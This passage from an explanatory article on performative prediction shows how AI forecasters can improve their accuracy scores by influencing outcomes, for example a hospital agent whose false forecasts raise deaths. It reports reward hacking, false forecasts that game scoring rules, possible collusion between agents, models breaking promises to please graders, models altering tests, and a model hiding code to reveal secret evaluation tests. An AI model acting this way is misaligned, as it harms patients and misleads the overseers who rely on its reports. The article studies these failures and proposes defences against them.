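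Agreement also penalises an agent that is better than its reviewers. In the running example, reviewers who think extra care should go to the patients in most danger would prefer the triage agent, although the rival saves ten more lives. Reviewers may also share the agent's mistakes. Dermatologists see many of their acne patients again and can learn which treatments work, so their agreement is reasonable evidence when an agent recommends a skin cream. Doctors who withdraw life support get no such feedback, so their agreement with a pessimistic agent is much weaker evidence.

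## What happens when the agent is rewarded by the outcome it can influence?

In the earlier examples, the agent influenced its own score by accident. The hospital acted on its flags, and this changed the records. The problem gets worse if developers use such scores to train an agent or to choose between versions of it, because a version that pushes outcomes towards its forecasts has an advantage.

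Suppose a company tries the three agents from the running example at similar hospitals and keeps the one with the highest AUC after deployment. The company keeps the mirror agent, which causes the most deaths, and discards the rival, which saves the most lives. Selecting by AUC is enough to produce this result, without anyone intending it or the mirror agent having a goal of its own.

An agent that chooses its own cases can also raise its score by picking ones that would probably succeed without its help. Suppose a funder rewards an agent for the share of its chosen projects that succeed. Safe projects succeed 90% of the time without a grant and 95% with one, while risky projects succeed 10% of the time without a grant and 50% with one. The agent gets the best score by choosing safe projects, although 100 grants would add only five successes among safe projects and 40 among risky ones.

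*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways an AI system could come to influence outcomes to improve its score, even if its developers never train it to do so. It may search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition between versions or companies may favour systems that influence outcomes. A system trained only on historical data, which it could not affect, may also behave differently once it can affect what it predicts.

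### How a reward for accuracy can favour a false forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper under ordinary conditions. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

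q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. An ordinary forecaster can't change it, so its best strategy is to report q, which makes (p − q)² zero.

If the forecast affects the event, both terms depend on p. In the hospital example, a forecast of p leads to a death rate of 0.2 + 0.6p. Substituting that rate for q gives the performative risk stated earlier, which the table splits into the two terms.

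| Forecast | Death rate | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Gap between forecast and death rate, squared | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Compared with the true forecast of 50%, a forecast of 0% or 100% adds 0.04 to the error because it is false, but subtracts 0.09 because it makes deaths easier to predict.

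A weaker performative effect can also reward an inaccurate forecast. Suppose 30% of a group of patients die if the forecast is 30%, and each percentage-point change in the forecast moves the death rate by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The true forecast of 30% has an expected error of 0.210. A forecast of 20% lowers the death rate to 27.5% and the expected error to 0.205, the lowest possible. For sicker patients with a true forecast of 70%, the same reward favours a forecast of 80%, which raises the death rate to 72.5%.

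Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proves that if outcomes drift towards the forecast, then under any strictly proper scoring rule a slightly false forecast scores better than the true one, unless the true one is 0%, 50% or 100%. Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed amount and penalising them if an audit finds a false report. This could work for a human expert on a salary, but Chan doubts that it carries over to algorithms, and the auditor would need a way to find out the true probability.

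A self-defeating forecast can reverse the direction. In the earlier hospital example, care is given in proportion to the forecast, so a forecast of p leads to a death rate of 0.30 − 0.5p. The true forecast is 20%, but a forecast of 27.5% scores better for accuracy because it brings more care and lowers the death rate to about 16%. Exaggerating the danger happens to save lives here, but a reward for accuracy favours whatever makes outcomes easier to predict, which may be good or bad for patients.

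### What it takes to reward honesty

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is known. They prove that if the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it rules out some outcome entirely.

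The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is also limited. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, it is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example with a slope of a quarter, the best-scoring forecast of 20% is 30 points from 50%, so the gap can be at most 7.5 points, which is exactly the gap between 20% and the resulting death rate of 27.5%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random response functions, the average gap was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. A weak influence therefore leaves the forecasts roughly right, but errors of several percentage points are common.

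For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different scoring rule, whose penalty for a false report grows exponentially with the probability, can make the gap as small as the designer likes. To keep the gap within two points in the first hospital, where the slope is 0.6, the penalty for the same small misreport must be about 150 times as large near 67% as near 50%. An agent trained on such a rule would probably learn little about patients whose risk is near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with a very small gap has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

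*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast only on its difference from the probability it leads to, so that making outcomes more predictable doesn't improve the score. A single outcome doesn't reveal that difference, but several can provide an unbiased estimate of it. For example, suppose two patients receive the same forecast p, have the same resulting risk of death q, and don't affect each other. For each patient, subtract 1 from p if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, then multiply the two results. The average of this product is (p − q)², which is lowest when the forecast is honest (p = q).

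In the first hospital, the agent forecasts 50% under this scoring method. Under the exponential rule, it forecasts 55% and the death rate is 53%. Both forecasts are honest or nearly so, and both cause at least 30 more deaths per 100 patients than a false forecast of zero. Rewarding honesty stops the agent from gaining by manipulation, but the hospital still has to change how staff respond to the forecast.

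When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts may be honest, with very different consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, publishing 10%, 60% or 90% would make the probability of a run match the published figure. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the system has no reason based on its score to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably keep the bank open.

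Ordinary retraining doesn't reward manipulation, because it doesn't account for how a new forecast will change outcomes, and any stable forecast it reaches is honest, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. But in the bank example, retraining ends at 10% if the newspaper's first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above, so the first forecast determines whether a run is likely.

### Forecasts for every option

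Another approach is to ask the agent to forecast the outcome of each possible action. As with outcome performativity, this removes the circularity if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. But Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can still reward false forecasts, because only the chosen action produces an outcome to score.

In the earlier example, the risk of death is 15% with extra care, 30% with usual care and 95% if staff withdraw care. If the hospital chooses the action with the lowest forecast risk, honest forecasts lead it to choose extra care. If the agent instead reports a 100% risk for both extra and usual care, the hospital withdraws care. The agent's expected squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.05, and the records never contradict the false forecasts. Doctors would notice forecasts this absurd, but they could easily miss a small distortion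 between two similar treatments.

Human experts can face the same incentive. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) discusses markets in which experts forecast the result of each option and earn money by improving on the previous forecast for the option chosen. Suppose a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports these figures, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert raises A's forecast to 70% but lowers B's below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert profits from having corrected A's forecast.

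*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that a market can strictly reward honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will never choose, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make each expert's own belief the uniquely best report.

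If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision-maker can divide each score by the chosen option's probability. A forecast for an option with a 1% chance then counts 100 times as much when that option is chosen, so on average the experts are paid as if every forecast had been tested. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

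The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose a bad option. To get honest forecasts about withdrawing care, the hospital would have to withdraw it from some patients at random, which no ethics committee should allow. Lowering the chance of withdrawal reduces the harm but increases the payments, and the earlier paper shows that the market's worst-case loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. For an AI agent, the payments are only a training signal, but Hudson notes that very rare choices require a very large amount of training data.

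The hospital can avoid randomising if it needs only a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker who wants the highest expected value can get the best recommendation by rewarding a single expert according to how good the outcome is. An agent rewarded for survival would have no reason to recommend withdrawing care, even if that made the outcome easier to predict. But the reward has to include everything the hospital cares about, such as side effects and the patient's wishes, and it doesn't by itself produce honest forecasts for the other options. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to such a reward can make the forecast accurate, at least for the chosen action.

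### Making forecasters compete

Hudson shows that making two or more agents compete can remove their incentive to influence the hospital's choice. Each agent's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If the hospital chooses an action whose outcome is easy to predict, every agent becomes more accurate, but none gains an advantage over the others.

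In the first version Hudson analyses, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each action. Suppose two agents both falsely report that patients always die under extra care and under usual care. Their forecasts are identical, so both score zero. If one agent switches to the true forecast of a 15% risk of death under extra care, the hospital chooses extra care. That agent's expected squared error is 0.13 and the other's is 0.85, so it leads by 0.72. An agent also loses by being falsely optimistic. If it reports that withdrawing care is safe, the hospital withdraws care, and the other agent wins because it reported a 95% risk of death.

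Hudson proves that whenever no agent can gain by changing only its own report (an equilibrium), the hospital chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all the agents report that action's risks honestly. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and actions alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this. The agents have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the hospital doesn't take. The hospital can strengthen that incentive by choosing at random, but only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the risks, so it never has to withdraw care as a test.

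These proofs assume that every agent knows the true probabilities, and the method could fail if the agents know different things. If one agent understands the effects of withdrawing care better than the other, it can expect to win whenever the hospital withdraws care, so it gains by making the alternatives look worse. Hudson leaves unequal knowledge to future work.

Collusion could also break the method. The agents' scores always sum to zero, so they can't all raise their scores by colluding, but two agents that shared another goal could agree on the same false forecasts and still score zero, as they would if both were honest. The risk seems greatest with two copies of the same model. With three or more agents and a hospital that averages their forecasts, Hudson's guarantee even depends on the agents cooperating, because one honest agent may be unable to correct the average alone.

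Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training accounted for how each forecast affected the decision-maker's choice, so the model could learn to manipulate that choice. With an ordinary accuracy reward, the model became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum rewards, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. One version, which used two slightly different forecasts from the same model, did this faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. That version tests slightly unequal information, but not two agents with different areas of expertise.

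### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A random event occasionally hides an answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

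This scheme uses a holdout to calculate the agent's reward. The triage agent would no longer lose points when extra care saves a flagged patient. Because the reward would depend only on baseline forecast accuracy, an agent would have no incentive to manipulate outcomes, but it also wouldn't be rewarded for helping patients. The mirror agent would therefore earn as much as the triage agent, and the rival would earn less than either.

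The answers can also be wrong for the people who read them. In the first hospital, the oracle would forecast a death rate of 20%, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast, but 32% would die once staff read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, reading the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not.

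Learning is also slow, because the system gets feedback only from forecasts that staff don't read. If it hides 1% of 10,000 forecasts, it learns from 100. Hiding 20% would let it learn from 2,000, but staff would have to work without those forecasts. The hospital can't replace a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting what happens when staff read the second one's answer.

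*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can read every real answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answers.

Hiding the answer doesn't work for choosing research projects, because the funder has to fund a project to see how it turns out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the system's choice along with a random project from the same list, and rewarding the system for how much better its choice does. This removes the advantage of having a grant, provided the two projects get equal support. The reward would still be very noisy, since chance can easily decide which of two projects does better.

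### What learning systems have done

A system with an incentive to influence outcomes won't necessarily learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), an early study, tested when systems learn this. In one test, a system predicted two random numbers. The best forecast for both was zero, but a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. A system could therefore improve its later score by accepting a worse one now.

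Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Many failed the test when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. The goal hadn't changed, so selection between copies must have made the difference, as it did for the company that kept the mirror agent. But selection wasn't always necessary. In another test, a simple trial-and-error learner that was supposed to consider only its immediate reward still gave up some of it for later reward in three of five runs.

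Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what its users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training improved the service's predictions faster, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate systems trained without it. The researchers tried moving each system between copies of its environment so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

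The more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines models' tendency to please whoever awards the score. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A model that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to distinguish the two.

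The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of putting the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise that as a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task.

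| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with those of users or developers, but their choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

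Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests when another organisation trained them on coding tasks. On one style choice, switching the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. Learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general, though to very different degrees.

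The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a disposition to please a grader, although they come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But no model in the study changed a later event to make its own forecast come true. Neither did GPT-5.6 Sol in an incident that Højmark and colleagues describe, in which it hid code in its submissions during an evaluation by METR to reveal the contents of secret tests. That manipulates the measurement, whereas the mirror agent's score rises because more patients die.

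| Study | What the system changed | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | The data or users it would later predict | Simulation |
| Hudson | The decision-maker's choice of action | Simulation |
| Højmark and colleagues | Its own coding style and honesty | Coding tasks |

In both simulations, systems influenced outcomes to improve their scores, but the researchers had built in the opportunity, and Hudson's training method rewarded manipulation directly. None of the three studies tested an agent whose forecasts could change what happened to real patients or borrowers. A hospital could test its own agent by training one copy on its scores after deployment and another on scores from a holdout, then comparing both on new patients whose forecasts staff never see. If the first copy's forecasts were more extreme and less accurate for these new patients, its training had probably rewarded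 influence over patients' outcomes.
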